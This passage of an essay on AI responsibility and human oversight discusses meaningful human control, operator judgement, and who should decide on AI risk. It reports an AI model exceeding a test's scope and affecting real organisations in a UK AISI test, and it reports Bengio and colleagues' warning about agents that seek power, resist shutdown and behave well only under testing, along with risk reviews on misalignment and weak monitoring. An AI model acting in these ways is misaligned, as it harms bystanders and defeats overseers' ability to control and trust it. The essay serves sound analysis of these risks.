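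Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also use the case of a drunk driver, who can't drive safely when the crash happens but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink. Likewise, a manager who let the agent learn without tests could be responsible for a harmful lesson. This narrows the responsibility gap Matthias described, but not when the manager couldn't have foreseen the danger. A company can keep meeting both conditions by repeating the pay-day test before each batch of lessons takes effect and having a named person accept the batch.

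The main difficulty with the account is that the tracking condition alone doesn't settle whose reasons the agent should follow or how reliably. The company may want its service back quickly, while a customer wants her unsaved order kept. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answer that this depends on the setting. A driverless car, for example, should follow the traffic rules set by a public authority, not its owner's personal reading of them. That is a good answer where such rules exist, but for most uses of AI agents somebody still has to write them. Veluwenkamp (2022) has since tried to make the idea easier for designers to apply in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*.

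### Relying on trained judgement

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera's default is not to use an opaque system unless it clearly improves on a simpler system or a person. They rely on experienced people to recognise the exceptions. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target, yet a person might hesitate on seeing that the soldier is bathing. No designer can list in advance every fact that might matter, but a person can notice one without looking for it. They also think an operator can learn how an opaque system tends to behave, as an animal handler does with an animal.

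People can exercise only so much judgement before they need rest, so Wood and Rebera treat it as a limited resource. They imagine a commander who can manage the current threats but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. If simpler systems and colleagues can't relieve her, she should consider handing an AI system a narrow task, such as launching interceptors at incoming missiles, to save her judgement for harder decisions. If she knows too little about the system to set sensible limits on it, she shouldn't use it.

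Good judgement needs feedback, however, and AI systems often give little. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, compare them with an MRI scanner. A radiologist knows that the image will be spoiled if a patient doesn't hold their breath, so she can pause the scan when she sees this happen. An AI system usually gives no such warning and can be badly wrong with high confidence, so its users may feel that they know it well when they don't. Buijsman and colleagues also describe students who gave good feedback on each other's work with an AI tool's help, but wrote shorter and more generic comments once they lost the tool. If supervising agents also wears down the supervisor, as Mitchell and colleagues argue in their later paper on oversight, judgement may be weakest in the people who use these systems most.

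Wood and Rebera reply that their default keeps the use of such systems irregular, so people continue to practise. But a commander who delegates only when she has to should finish the day with almost no capacity for judgement left, and if she has plenty, she delegated too much. That is a poor rule for anyone who might face an unexpected problem. An engineer who plans to be exhausted by 6 a.m. will be in no state to handle a failure at 5:50. She also has to recognise her own tiredness, which becomes harder as she tires. Superiors can take the decision away from her, but a small company may have only one engineer awake. The company would do better to decide during office hours when the agent may take over, and to rely on the engineer's judgement at night only for cases the plan didn't cover.

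The proposal to use trained judgement as one layer of safety, alongside technical measures and institutional rules, is sound. But a company that relies on judgement as its main safeguard should first test its engineers with planted errors to find out how often they judge correctly.

### What people lose by doing without a system

Refusing to use a system can also harm people. In the Swedish screening trial, AI support raised the share of cancers detected at screening by 6.7 percentage points. If that held elsewhere, a screening programme that rejected the software because nobody could explain its scores would miss about 67 more of every 1,000 cancers. Some of these might never have caused harm, but others would have, and the women affected would not learn that a better method had been available. London had this kind of loss in mind when he criticised the preference for simpler models.

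The human alternative to an AI system is often a tired, overworked person. The commander who refuses all help may make small mistakes that add up until people die. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check caught many more of the dangerous commands than people did, so a company that insisted on human approval alone, out of caution, could end up less safe. People may not be easier to understand either, since a radiologist can't always say what made a shadow look suspicious.

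Waiting for an engineer can add up to a lot of lost service. Suppose an application stops 50 times a year at night. An engineer takes 40 minutes to wake up, diagnose the fault and restart it, so customers lose 2,000 minutes of service. The agent takes one minute each time, or 50 minutes a year, but makes one serious mistake a year. On lost service alone, the agent is better unless that mistake causes more than 1,950 minutes of it, about 32 hours. But if the mistake could destroy the only copy of customers' records, comparing minutes of lost service is not enough to decide between them.

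Defenders of a risky design should compare it with the next safest design, but they sometimes compare it with having no system at all. Amazon's advertising teams, for example, saved time while people still controlled the repairs, so the time saved doesn't justify autonomous repairs. Similarly, a lender can't claim the full benefit of automated credit scoring as a reason for using an inscrutable model if, as Rudin would expect, a readable one does almost as well.

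### Whether people hold machines to a higher standard

If hospitals accept doctors who can't fully explain a diagnosis, it may seem unfair to demand a full explanation from software. Human decisions also vary for bad reasons, and Mitchell and colleagues mention mood, hunger and lack of sleep, none of which affects an AI agent. But they point out that language models can be highly inconsistent for other reasons, and that treating everyone identically can disadvantage people who need more help.

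One good reason to ask more of machines than of people in some respects is that copies of the same system share the same flaws. Suppose 1,000 clinics each employ a radiologist, and each radiologist independently has a 1% chance of being unable to recognise a certain rare tumour. On average, 10 clinics will miss it, and their patients can get a second opinion at another clinic. Now suppose all 1,000 clinics use the same software, which has a 1% chance of the same blind spot. The average is still 10, but either every clinic has the blind spot or none does, and a second opinion from the same software is useless.

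People also know more about how other people fail than about how AI systems fail. A hospital manager can see that a doctor is exhausted or working outside her speciality, but an AI system may give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. A doctor can also take responsibility for a mistake. Wood and Rebera hold that a machine can take over the tasks in a person's role but never the responsibility, which has to pass to someone else.

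This supports demanding more test results from machines than from people, especially as software is easier to test, but it doesn't justify demanding explanations from machines in every case. A hospital can run a program on 10,000 old mammograms overnight and repeat the test after every update, but it can't ask a radiologist to do that. A fair rule would hold machines and people to the same standard for results, require more evidence that the machine meets it, and require reasons from either when someone needs them to correct or contest a decision. A bank that must tell a refused applicant what counted against her should have to do so whether a model or a loan officer made the decision.

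### Harm that nobody can undo

Comparing average results works poorly when the worst outcome would make the mistake impossible to correct. Bengio and colleagues fear that a highly capable agent with the wrong goals could seek power, resist attempts to stop it, and cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. Such an agent might behave well in tests because its learned goal produces the wanted behaviour there but different behaviour later. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superhuman AI above 10%.

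A good record can't rule out rare disasters. By the calculation used for the server agent's test runs, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show, from the record alone, that the chance of one is below 0.1% a year. The record would also have to come from systems similar to the next one, and that similarity is unlikely if each generation can do things its predecessor couldn't. And developers can't learn from the first failure if nobody survives it or regains control.

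Bengio and colleagues apply the precautionary principle, which calls for great care when a possible harm is extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown. One objection is that some patients would die waiting for cures if research slowed down. Bengio and colleagues reply that a non-agentic AI could still speed up medical research, so avoiding agents wouldn't mean giving up progress. If they are wrong, there would be a real trade-off between precaution and patients' lives. The principle is still more persuasive for systems that could plausibly cause a worldwide disaster than for an AI that reads mammograms, whose mistakes doctors can discover and which a hospital can stop using.

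AI companies already have to make such judgements about their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and treats irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. It calls severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely", but says that if such misalignment existed, it is only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its overall rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

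METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

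The argument that a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe weakens with each more capable model. Measuring capability is also getting harder. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested, though it still sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting rapid progress in the abilities AI research requires, and growing difficulty in measuring them, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

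METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI systems will take over the research that produces their successors. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. A developer that argues its models are safe because their capabilities are limited therefore needs a replacement argument ready before its tests stop giving clear results, and the current model's good behaviour won't provide one.

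### Who decides, and for whom

A user can accept some risks on her own behalf. If a programmer lets an agent edit her private files without asking her, and understands that it may ruin them, she bears the loss. But her consent doesn't cover other people. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an agent with access to a user's phone conversations and social media, which could publish intimate details about the people the user talks to. Those people may not even know that she uses an agent.

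An AI system's actions sometimes affect people who have no connection with the user. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, which was their standard practice then but no longer is. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic notified everyone affected by four separate incidents in its own tests. Notifying people lets them repair the damage, but it doesn't replace asking their permission first.

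Asking permission from everyone an AI system might harm isn't practical. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking each one, and societies deal with this through speed limits, driving tests and compulsory insurance. Pedestrians have a say in these rules as citizens. AI systems need a similar arrangement, in which public bodies have a greater role in the decision when more of the harm would fall on people who gain nothing from the system, or when the harm would be harder to reverse.

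| Who bears the harm | Example | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| The user | An agent ruins its owner's drafts | The user, after a clear warning |
| Customers or patients | A restart loses orders, or software misses a cancer | The company or clinic, within public rules and with a duty to compensate people |
| Strangers | An agent breaks into an unrelated company's system | Public authorities, which set limits that no contract can waive |
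| Everyone | People lose control of a very powerful AI | Governments acting together |

The developer usually has the most knowledge, so its advice matters in every row, but it also profits from a favourable answer. Outside reviewers can help only as far as the developer lets them see and publish the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers had extensive access to confidential information and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason deserves some weight, since faster competitors could increase the danger. But the redactions leave the public relying on conclusions it can't check, so a government deciding whether to allow the next model would need its own experts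 to examine the redacted evidence in confidence.
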